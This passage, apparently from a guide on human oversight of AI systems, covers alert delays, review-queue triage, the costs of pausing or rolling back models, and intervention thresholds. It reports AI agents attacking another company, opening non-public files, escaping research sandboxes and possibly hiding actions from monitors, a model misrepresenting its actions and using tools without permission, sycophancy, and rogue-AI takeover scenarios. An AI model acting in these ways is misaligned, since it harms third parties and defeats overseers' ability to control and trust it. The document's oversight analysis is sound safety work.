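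Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied to algorithmic trading in the EU since 2018, addresses two of the five steps. To shorten detection, it requires investment firms to have monitoring systems that raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. To shorten the action, it requires a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. Somebody still has to understand the alert and decide to act on it, and cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse completed trades.

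### When nobody notices for days

At Knight, people knew within minutes that something was wrong. With AI agents, detection alone can take longer than the harm.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. In a separate incident on 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later.

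In both cases, it was too late to prevent the original harm by the time OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Even a stop button that worked instantly would have made no difference to the attack or to the opening of the files. OpenAI could still act to prevent a repetition, and it later paused some of its training.

These dates show how long OpenAI took but not why. Its staff may have seen no warning, in which case OpenAI needed better monitoring. Or they may have seen signs and not connected them with their own agents. In that case, more alerts might not have helped, just as Knight's 97 emails didn't.

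The refund agent can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose on Monday morning it starts treating every late parcel as lost, and the automatic check misses 5 of the resulting wrong refunds an hour. The reviewer blocks the few that are flagged but doesn't recognise the pattern until Wednesday afternoon, after 25 working hours. The manager then takes an hour to decide, and the technical staff take two hours to correct the rule. By then, 140 wrong refunds have gone out.

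The organisation would avoid 5 of those refunds if the technical staff worked twice as fast, and 75 if somebody checked a random sample of unflagged payments at the end of each day and found the pattern on Monday evening.

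## Which case should be handled first?

Whether a person can intervene in time also depends on the case's place in the queue. The refund reviewer has so far checked payments in order of arrival, so a $10 refund that came in first can delay the review of a $900 one until after the money has been paid out.

Giving every case the same careful review doesn't help either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that this spreads reviewers' attention thin, and that as agents do more work, reviewers start to skim, queues stall or teams weaken the checks. It recommends concentrating on fewer cases, but does not measure whether this saves reviewers any attention.

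### Severity and urgency

Gaube and colleagues use "priority" to mean both severity, which is how bad the harm would be, and urgency, which is how soon somebody has to act to prevent it. A wrong $15 refund that becomes final in five minutes is urgent but minor. A hiring tool that marks down applicants whose first language isn't English can do serious harm, but if nobody will use the scores until next week, the hiring manager can deal with it tomorrow.

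An overseer who ranks cases by severity alone would start with the hiring tool and lose $15 for no benefit. If they rank by urgency alone, they might keep handling small refunds as they come in and not get to the hiring tool before the applicants are rejected.

It also matters whether help can still work. Merck Manuals' *Triage Classification* puts patients who have no pulse, aren't breathing and are unlikely to survive with the available resources in the "expectant" class, not the "immediate" one. Similarly, if a payment becomes final in 2 minutes and a review takes 4 minutes, the reviewer can't block it in time. Although it is the most urgent case in the queue, the reviewer should open a payment that can still be blocked.

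### How medical alarms get their priority

IEC 60601-1-8 is an international standard for alarms on medical equipment such as ventilators and infusion pumps. Manufacturers give each alarm a high, medium or low priority, based mainly on how severe the harm would be if nobody corrected the problem and how soon it would begin. Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, a guide to this part of the standard, describes three speeds of onset:

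- Immediate problems are likely to injure or kill within seconds to several minutes, for example when the heart stops.
- Prompt problems take at least several minutes to do so, as with high or low blood pressure.
- Delayed problems take many minutes to hours, as when a pump for intravenous fluids fails.

Under IEC (2020), an amendment to the standard, staff should interrupt their other work for a high-priority alarm and rearrange it for a medium-priority one. For a low-priority alarm, they only need to be aware of the problem and plan for it.

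The standard deals with medical equipment, so we can apply it to AI oversight only loosely:

| Case | Harm if nobody acts | Onset | Suggested priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent has started deleting a hospital's patient records | Severe and hard to reverse | Seconds | High: drop everything else |
| A wrong $15 refund is about to become final | Minor | Five minutes | Medium: handle it next |
| A hiring tool marks down non-native speakers | Severe for the people it excludes | Next week | Medium: make time for it tomorrow |

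The refund and the hiring tool are both rated medium priority, but for opposite reasons. An overseer who sees only "medium" can't tell which must be handled first, so the queue should also show the deadline.

Har-El's guide recommends choosing the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows, and notes that many types of equipment need no high-priority alarms. The IEC considers high-priority alarms that don't need a quick response harmful to staff performance and patient safety. Frequent alarms can also cause alarm fatigue, which resembles the approval fatigue of Claude Code users.

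Definitions of "immediate" vary. In *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care*, Colquhoun, Davis and colleagues (2021) describe hospital software that uses the same two factors. They call the onset of harm immediate if there usually isn't enough time for a person to correct the problem. By that definition, an alarm for immediate harm may call someone too late to prevent it. Har-El's guide recommends automatic protection against hazards that develop too fast for any operator, which Knight Capital also lacked.

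### How many alarms can be urgent?

Operators of chemical plants and refineries have long had to deal with too many alarms. Emerson, a maker of industrial control systems, lists typical targets for them:

| Measure | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator per hour | Fewer than 12 | More than 18 |
| Share of high-priority alarms | About 5% | More than 15% |
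| Share of medium-priority alarms | About 15% | More than 25% |
| Share of low-priority alarms | About 80% | Less than 50% |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | Fewer than 5 on any day | More than 5 |

The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that the industry guides EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 all treat 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage in the long run. It adds that such targets are based largely on the experience of the companies that helped write the guides.

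The refund reviewer also gets 12 cases an hour, but the workload may still be unsafe because the target doesn't account for how long each case takes. A reviewer who needed 10 minutes per case could handle only six an hour.

The recommended shares are easier to transfer. exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* cites the principle in ISA-18.2 that higher priorities should be rarer. Under the recommended shares, about 6 of the 120 payments flagged in ten hours would be high priority, or one every 100 minutes. In practice, people tend to rate too many alarms as high priority. A university thesis by Hills found that the share of high-priority alarms in company data averaged 5 to 6 times the standard limit. In the refund queue, that would mean 30 to 36 high-priority payments, or one every 17 to 20 minutes, and the label would be much less useful to the reviewer.

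A fixed share is also unsuitable when many cases fail together. In an alarm flood, alarms come faster than an operator can manage. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes. During a courier outage, the reviewer should put all payments on hold instead of working out which one to handle first.

### The c-mu rule

Priority levels don't settle which of two medium-priority cases to open first. If each case loses money at a steady rate while it waits, queueing theory offers a simple answer called the c-mu rule. Here c is the cost of waiting per minute and μ is the rate at which the reviewer can finish such cases, which is 1 divided by the expected handling time:

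Priority = c × μ = cost of waiting per minute / expected handling time in minutes

The reviewer first takes the case with the highest loss per minute divided by the minutes needed to handle it. Suppose case A loses $4 a minute and takes 4 minutes to handle, while case B loses $6 a minute and takes 12 minutes. A scores 4 / 4 = 1 and B scores 6 / 12 = 0.5, so A goes first even though B loses money faster.

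| Order | Loss from A | Loss from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 4 minutes × $4 = $16 | 16 minutes × $6 = $96 | $112 |
| B first | 16 minutes × $4 = $64 | 12 minutes × $6 = $72 | $136 |

Taking A first makes B wait 4 extra minutes, which costs $24. Taking B first makes A wait 12 extra minutes, which costs $48. Taking A first therefore saves $24.

The reviewer doesn't need to know the handling times exactly. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) reports that, in a wide range of settings, using current estimates and updating them as cases finish works nearly as well as knowing the true times. The extra loss from starting without the true times stays below a fixed limit, however long the queue runs. The loss from waiting is harder to learn, because finishing a case reveals how long it took but not the loss a longer delay would have caused.

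### Deadlines and sudden harm

Waiting to deal with a wrong refund costs nothing for 30 minutes, and then the organisation loses the whole amount. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule*, confirm that the c-mu rule is optimal when the cost of waiting builds up at a constant rate, but show that a common extension of the rule handles deadlines badly. The extension uses the current cost of waiting, so a case with a deadline gets priority only after it has missed the deadline.

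Suppose the reviewer can choose between an $80 refund that becomes final in 6 minutes and a $200 refund that becomes final in 25 minutes. Each review takes 4 minutes. If the reviewer starts with the larger refund, the review of the smaller one finishes after 8 minutes, 2 minutes too late. In the opposite order, both decisions arrive in time. If any order meets every deadline for the waiting cases, taking the earliest deadline first will too. If no order does, the reviewer has to let some payments go through unreviewed, and should favour the cases with the most money at risk per minute of review.

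Li and colleagues propose using the cost expected a little later instead of the current cost. How far ahead they look depends on how busy the queue is. For a single type of case, they look ahead by an average of 1 / (μ − λ), which is also the average time from flag to decision, so a busier reviewer should start on cases with deadlines sooner.

In simulations, the method beat the other rules tested, but the paper doesn't prove it is optimal. The method also assumes that the cost of further delay never falls as a case gets older. That doesn't fit refunds, because the reviewer gains nothing by hurrying once the money has gone.

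Harm can also come suddenly, without a known deadline. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each minute of deleting a database worth $5,000. The expected loss is $50 a minute, which we could use in the c-mu rule. But such a probability is usually a guess, and an average is a poor guide to a loss that the organisation couldn't survive. It is safer to remove the agent's permission to delete first, and then review the case in its turn.

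### Dividing people among robots and agents

Robotics researchers faced a similar problem when a few people had to help many robots. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents methods that give each robot a priority score and send the available people to the robots with the highest scores. The robots also learn from the help they get. In a simulation with 100 robots, the paper's new method achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the methods it was compared with, where return means the fleet's performance relative to the amount of human help. Rare disasters can have little effect on a ratio like this, so an overseer should count them separately.

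AI agents compete for attention when they need information from the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites an internal Anthropic study in which employees managed competing requests from agents and developed tools to triage them. In the paper's model, each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search for that information, ask the person or do other work, and every period of delay carries a penalty.

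They prove that no score calculated from each task alone always picks the right question to answer first. In their example, the person can answer one question per period, and the agents have no other work to do:

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 compared with 6.135. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, for an expected total cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65, although nothing about A or B has changed. This is because agent A will probably find its own answer while the person helps B, which leaves the person free to help C next. The wrong order raises the expected cost by less than 1% with two tasks and about 4% with three, so a simple score may often be good enough.

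Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the person. If both agents can only wait for an answer, the estimate is the lower of their two delay costs multiplied by the average wait for the person. For example, if the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the average wait is 2 and the estimate is 1 × 2 = 2. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the method cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

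The model assumes that every search result and human answer is correct, and that the system can estimate how likely a search is to succeed. It counts the harm caused by delay but not the harm caused when an agent acts on a false assumption without asking.

### When the score rests on the system's own confidence

An agent won't request help with an error it hasn't detected, and ranking cases by the agent's confidence has the same weakness. Suppose the refund agent reports 97% confidence whenever it treats a late parcel as lost, because the case fits its faulty rule, and 60% confidence when a receipt is blurry. If the least confident cases come first, the reviewer will spend the day on blurry receipts while the agent issues the late-parcel refunds without review.

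An agent's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%, possibly because the second system's errors were easier to single out.

The remedy is to include signals that don't come from the agent. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, used an algorithm that brought in a human worker when a customer seemed frustrated or sceptical. Workers could also step in on their own initiative. Customer ratings fell more in chats the algorithm escalated for frustration than in chats where workers chose to step in. Frustration may therefore be a late warning, though the comparison doesn't show that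 human help made things worse, because these customers were already unhappy.

For refunds, useful signals might be the amount, the customer's earlier claims and a delivery record from a second source. A second AI model that reads the same courier data is less useful, because bad data would cause errors in both models. The organisation can test the ranking by planting refunds it knows are wrong and checking how high they rank.

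### Cases that nobody reaches

Even a good ranking can leave low-priority cases unnoticed. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors in Improving the Safety* describes a patient monitoring system that doesn't announce lower-priority alarms while a higher-priority one is active. Staff have to check a drop-down list to find them.

If 16 flagged payments arrive each hour and the reviewer can handle 15, at least one an hour will go out unreviewed. A reviewer who always picks the payment with the highest score will miss the low-scoring ones, and so never find out whether the low scores were correct.

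A time limit for every priority class is a partial remedy. *Medical priority dispatch codes* shows that Finnish ambulance crews should reach even the lowest-priority patients within 120 minutes. A review queue can imitate this by raising a case's priority as it waits. IEC's amendment defines an alarm state for when nobody has accepted or rejected responsibility within a set period, which makes neglected alarms visible. Neither measure adds capacity, so an overloaded reviewer will still miss some time limits.

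Random sampling gives every case some chance of review, including those the automatic check never flagged, but a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the late-parcel error sends out 50 wrong refunds in a ten-hour day, among about 1,880 unflagged payments. At 12 flagged cases an hour, the reviewer has two idle hours that day, enough to check 30 of the unflagged payments at random. This gives about a 56% chance of finding at least one wrong refund. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check about 110 payments, which takes more than seven hours. Sampling more heavily after a change, such as a new courier or an update to the agent, would improve the odds for the same effort, as long as every other payment keeps some chance of selection.

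## What does stopping or delaying an AI system cost?

During a courier outage, the refund reviewer can hold every payment. This prevents wrong refunds but also keeps customers with valid claims from getting their money. Gaube and colleagues note that the negative consequences people expect from errors and interventions influence how they interpret warning signs. An overseer who fears the consequences of a stop may therefore be slower to conclude that anything is wrong.

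### Three costs and who bears them

The cost of stopping a system has three parts:

- The cost of the intervention is the labour, equipment and computing power needed to carry it out.
- The cost of lost service is what the system would have done for people while it was off.
- The cost of delay is what people lose because something arrives later than it should.

Delaying a service is different from losing it, though the two are easy to confuse. Customers whose refunds are put on hold for two hours still get their money. But if a chatbot that helps stranded travellers is off for two hours, some of them will miss their last train, and an answer the next morning won't help them.

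| Intervention | Carrying it out | Lost service | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the head-scan tool | The hospital pays for staff time | Radiologists lose help in spotting urgent scans | Some patients wait longer for a diagnosis |
| Holding refund payments | The organisation pays for the reviewer's time | None while the agent keeps deciding cases | Customers get their money later |
| Withholding an updated chatbot | The developer pays for more training and tests | None while the old version keeps running | Users get improvements later, and the developer may earn less |

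Whoever decides to stop a system usually feels the consequences within hours, while the harm of letting it run often falls on somebody else. A clinical lead who suspends the head-scan tool will hear complaints from colleagues the same morning, whereas a patient whose bleeding the tool missed may never learn why the diagnosis came late. The imbalance can also encourage people to intervene too often. If managers blame a reviewer for every wrong refund but never for a slow one, the reviewer has good reason to hold far too many payments.

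### Rolling back GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Their concerns were more about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. The company had to decide whether to withhold the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

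OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Users were exposed to the update for up to five days, although the new instructions reduced its effects towards the end.

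Users lost little service in the rollback because OpenAI still had a working older version. The rollback presumably delayed other improvements, since the update was also meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Withholding the update before release would have caused the same delay but spared users the harm. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the rollback, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful content, which probably put people who were already vulnerable at the greatest risk.

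In hindsight, waiting was clearly the better choice, but that would have been less clear at the time. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. A company that waits whenever a tester feels uneasy will delay some good updates too. OpenAI has since accepted such delays in principle by committing to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when its measurements look good.

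### Withdrawing a model that people like

OpenAI provoked a stronger reaction in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

The April rollback had left people with nearly the same model as before, while the August removal took away a model they had chosen to use. OpenAI had already noted in its posts about the rollback that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. For these users, a replacement may be a loss even if it scores better on tests.

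This was a product decision, not a response to a new safety fault, so we can't tell from it how users would have reacted to a withdrawal that came with a safety warning. It shows that a company can lose goodwill by withdrawing a model even when it offers a more capable replacement. Advance notice and a period with both models available would probably have reduced that loss, but in an emergency there may be no time for either.

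User protests are also weak evidence that a model is good for people. Some qualities that make a model dangerous can make it popular, as early testing of the sycophantic update suggests. An organisation that treats user complaints as proof that it should not have intervened could end up keeping the behaviour it wanted to remove.

### The pauses and the shelved release of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times after its agents gained access to systems they were not supposed to reach.

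| Decision | What stopped | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | To secure and test the research environments and extend monitoring | The pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August |
| September pause | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access through a configuration error | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
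| Shelved release, announced on 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model fell short of OpenAI's standards for safety and alignment | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued during the August pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that many tasks involving the company's new Astra model would stay paused until staff had moved them to more secure environments. A pause can also delay the work that would make the system safer, and OpenAI limited this delay by moving safety and alignment research first.

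The September pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. So some of the time OpenAI spent on the pause improved security, including for people outside the company.

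The restart does not prove that the environments are now safe. The day before OpenAI announced it, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in the company's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

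OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before customers had the model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the model more often misrepresented its actions to users and used external tools without asking. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, so it did not lose its whole investment.

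Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations in the summer of 2026 and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure, and the reports on the end of the September pause contain none either. OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout the pause, so multiplying its revenue by the number of paused days would not produce a useful estimate.

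OpenAI also kept releasing new models during the pause. Its list of releases shows GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. The company advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as close to Astra in intelligence at a fifth of the price, so customers waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra could buy a partial substitute one day after OpenAI shelved it. A longer pause would have been more noticeable, because a company can only release models it has already trained.

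If we treat GPT-6.2 Astra as the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra, customers got the top model 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have been released. We don't know how much they would have gained from having it sooner.

Letting an AI system continue under supervision requires extra computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though the share varies a lot between tasks. This extra computing is needed for as long as the work continues, whereas the losses from a pause stop soon after the pause ends.

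### Reputation can suffer either way

When a developer stops a system, the public learns that something is wrong with it. Asianet Newsable attributed the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra to "safety failures" in a headline that also mentioned Anthropic's launch of a new model. A reader could easily have taken the news as evidence that OpenAI was doing worse than its rival, even though OpenAI had caught the problem before release, as a safety process is supposed to do.

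A company that keeps running a system it knows is faulty is betting that nobody will find out or that nothing serious will happen. The longer it knows about the fault without acting, the worse its position if it loses that bet, because it then has to explain both the fault and its silence. A company that pauses voluntarily can choose which work to stop and when to resume. If it waits, a regulator or court may decide the timing and scope instead, as happened to Cruise when California suspended its permits. In 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks.

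How a company explains a stop matters too. OpenAI had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance, and the update's faulty behaviour was already a big story when the company first posted about it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found that post "relatively thin". Two days later OpenAI published a longer account that described the testers' doubts and the decision to overrule them. This account admitted to more mistakes than the first, but Willison was delighted with it and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the kind of report that engineers write after a service fails.

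None of these cases shows how much reputation a company lost or saved. Researchers can compare a listed company's share price with the rest of the stock market around the day of a recall or an outage. This gives a rough figure, but it combines the effect of the stop with the effect of the fault that made it necessary. OpenAI was not listed in 2026, so researchers could not use this method for it. To separate the two effects, they would need to compare companies that had similar faults, some of which stopped their systems promptly and some of which did not. Companies tend not to publicise the faults they decide to tolerate.

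### Does commercial pressure keep systems running?

Overseers can face pressure not to intervene before anyone discusses a shutdown. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of examining them critically. If the refund reviewer's bonus depends on how many payments go out within 30 minutes, each hold costs the reviewer money, even though the rules allow holds.

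The GPT-4o update is the best-documented case here of a decision by a whole company. OpenAI says that positive signals from users outweighed its testers' doubts. User approval is commercially valuable, so this is consistent with commercial incentives favouring release. But OpenAI may also have believed that a model people liked was a better model. It didn't mention revenue or competitors in its posts as reasons for the launch.

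The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, suggests that a company can hold back a model despite pressure to release it. OpenAI announced the decision on the day of Anthropic's launch and the day before its own developer conference, when a new flagship model would have been especially welcome. The pressure continued afterward. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated battle between the two companies for business customers. GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing alone doesn't show that either event influenced the release date.

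Competition makes stopping expensive mainly for a company that stops alone, because its customers can switch to competitors. If all the leading companies paused together, each would still lose time, but none would fall behind the others. This may be one reason OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. An agreement to pause together works only if the companies can check that their competitors have stopped.

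### Partial restrictions and planned stops

Companies can usually restrict one model, tool or type of task instead of shutting down the whole system. They can also prepare for a stop so that it does less damage.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains rare measurements of the effects of stopping or delaying an AI system. On 20 July the company shut down the service that executed code for its training runs, then restored it with tight restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. On 7 August OpenAI imposed a narrower restriction that required the Astra model to run in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

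These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total beforehand, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers who couldn't use Astra mostly used the machines for other work.

The 2% fall in computing power understates how much the narrow restriction disrupted research. Computing power measures activity, not results, and researchers had presumably been using Astra because they expected more from it than from other models. The restriction also came after the July shutdown, when Astra's allocation had already fallen and teams had been forced to reorganise their work. Even so, the difference between the 2% fall and the sharp fall after the shutdown is large enough to suggest that a narrow restriction disrupts research much less than a shutdown does.

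A narrow restriction doesn't help if it misses the danger. When computing power moves from a restricted model to an unrestricted one, some of the risk may move with it. Removing one tool from an agent won't help much if the agent can do the same damage with another. A broad stop makes more sense when people don't yet know how a system got around its limits. That may have been the case in September, when OpenAI paused all its most capable models. Once people have found the cause, they can narrow the restriction.

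Preparation makes stopping easier in other ways. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update because it had an older version to return to. During the company's training runs, if the teams on duty can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority monitoring alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. They only have to stop that activity, and they don't have to debate its commercial value first. The rule will sometimes pause harmless work, but resuming one training run is far easier than dealing with an attack on another company.

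### Interventions that would be disasters themselves

For some imaginable emergencies, every available intervention is terrible. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers an AI system that has spread across the world's computers and is about to cause a catastrophe. It examines three ways to fight back:

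- A nuclear explosion high above the Earth would create an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics over a wide area.
- A global internet shutdown would cut the connections that the AI uses to spread and act.
- A specialised "tool AI" would hunt down the rogue system.

Three ways to stop an AI that is out of human control are an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and a second AI that hunts it down. All three have uncertain chances of success and could cause severe collateral damage. A pulse strong enough to disable the AI's computers could also disable power grids, water pumps and hospital equipment, and people would die as a result. An internet shutdown would interrupt payments, supply chains and much of the communication governments would need to coordinate their response. The hunting AI would have to break into computers around the world, and its makers might lose control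 of it too.

Vermeer chose options that a single actor could in principle carry out at short notice. This makes them more available in an emergency, but it also means that one government could impose the damage on billions of people who had no say in the decision. The paper is a preliminary analysis of an event that has never happened, so its conclusions can't be based on experience. But it gives a strong reason to invest in smaller interventions that work earlier, while the system is still on computers that somebody controls.

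### What does a late refund cost?

In the refund example, suppose that holding a payment for more than 30 minutes costs the organisation an average of $6 in complaints and goodwill credits, on top of the $3 for the reviewer's time.

So far, a flagged payment has gone out by default if the reviewer didn't get to it within 30 minutes. The organisation could instead hold every flagged payment until the reviewer has decided. At 12 flagged payments an hour, about 22% take longer than 30 minutes, or about 27 of the 120 in a ten-hour day. Holding those 27 costs about $160. Around 5 of them are wrong, so the delay costs about $30 for each wrong payment that the reviewer gets a chance to block.

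At 14 cases an hour, the organisation holds about 61% of payments beyond the limit, or about 85 of 140, and pays about $510. The cost of delay is more than three times what it was at 12 cases an hour, though the number of cases has risen by a sixth.

Holding all payments costs much more because it also delays the ones that nobody flagged. The agent decides about 200 refunds an hour. Suppose the manager is in a meeting for an hour, and the reviewer holds every refund from that hour until the meeting ends. The refunds from the first half of the hour, about 100 of them, wait longer than 30 minutes, which costs $600. If only 10 of those 100 involve late parcels, the type of case that the agent gets wrong, holding just the late-parcel refunds would cost $60 and stop the same errors. To do this, the reviewer must already know that late parcels are the problem, and the payment system must be able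 to pick them out.

A flat $6 is a simplification, since a customer who waits two days will probably complain more than one who waits 31 minutes. The $6 also covers only what the organisation pays, and a customer who needed the refund to pay a bill on time may lose more than that.

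## When is intervening riskier than leaving the system alone?

Holding a valid refund only delays it, but refusing one means the customer doesn't get the money, complains and may stop buying from the organisation. Whether intervening is riskier than leaving the system alone depends on how likely the system is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The four outcomes

An AI system's output is either right or wrong, and the overseer either intervenes or leaves it alone:

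| | The output is wrong | The output is right |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer intervenes | Right intervention: prevents harm | Wrong intervention: causes harm D |
| The overseer leaves it alone | Missing intervention: allows harm L | Right inaction: there was nothing to fix |

In the refund example, suppose that blocking a valid payment costs $30 in complaints, extra work and lost sales (D = $30), and that letting a wrong payment through costs $200 on average (L = $200).

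An overseer's response to a real error can also make it worse, as when Knight Capital's staff spread a fault to seven more servers. L should therefore be the net harm that the intervention would prevent. If taking a tool offline would prevent $200 of harm but cause $80 of new harm, L is $120.

### How sure does the overseer have to be?

Let p be the probability that the output is wrong. Intervening does harm only if the output was right, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × D. Leaving the output alone does harm only if it was wrong, so its expected harm is p × L. Intervening is the better choice when

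p × L > (1 − p) × D

which we can rearrange to

p > D / (D + L)

For the refunds, the threshold is 30 / (30 + 200), or 13%. The reviewer should block a payment that has a 15% chance of being wrong, even though it is probably right, because a missed error costs almost seven times as much as a needless block.

The threshold changes with the amount at stake. If a wrong block always costs $30, it looks like this:

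| Refund | Block if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|
| $20 | 60% |
| $200 | 13% |
| $900 | 3% |

A reviewer who blocks any payment that is "probably wrong" applies a 50% threshold to payments of any size. That lets through too many doubtful $900 refunds and stops some $20 refunds that aren't worth blocking.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives a similar threshold for a program that decides whether to act on a user's behalf. The program, LookOut, read a user's emails and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz assigned values to acting and not acting, both when the user wanted help and when they didn't, and calculated the probability at which acting and not acting were equally good. The formula above is the same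 calculation, with a person deciding whether to correct a machine.

Horvitz also pointed out that the threshold depends on the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should be more certain before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more if LookOut fails to help, which lowers the threshold. Overseers' thresholds should shift for similar reasons. For example, suspending a hospital's head-scan tool does more harm on a night when the department is short of radiologists than on a quiet morning.

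### What does an imperfect reviewer add?

One flagged payment in five is wrong, so p is 20% before anyone reviews the case. Letting every flagged payment through costs an average of 0.2 × $200 = $40 per case, while blocking them all costs 0.8 × $30 = $24. An organisation without a reviewer should therefore block every flagged payment, even though four in five are valid.

Now suppose a reviewer misses 20% of the wrong payments and blocks 5% of the right ones:

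- Missed errors cost 0.2 × 20% × $200 = $8.00 per case.
- Wrong blocks cost 0.8 × 5% × $30 = $1.20 per case.

The total is $9.20 per case, excluding labour and delay. Most of it comes from missed errors, so catching wrong payments matters more than avoiding unnecessary blocks. If the reviewer missed 57% of the wrong payments, the total would be $24, the same as blocking every payment unread. If they missed 86%, the share of dangerous commands that testers approved in Anthropic's study, it would be about $36.

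Horvitz gave LookOut a third option of asking the user. Asking is less useful than acting correctly but less annoying than acting wrongly, so it is the best choice when the chance that acting is correct is neither high nor low. For the refunds, the third option is a review. With $3 of labour included, reviewing a $200 refund is the cheapest choice if the refund has between about a 3% and a 37% chance of being wrong. Below 3%, the review costs more than it saves. Above 37%, blocking the payment without review is cheaper, because a reviewer who misses a fifth of the errors would let too many through.

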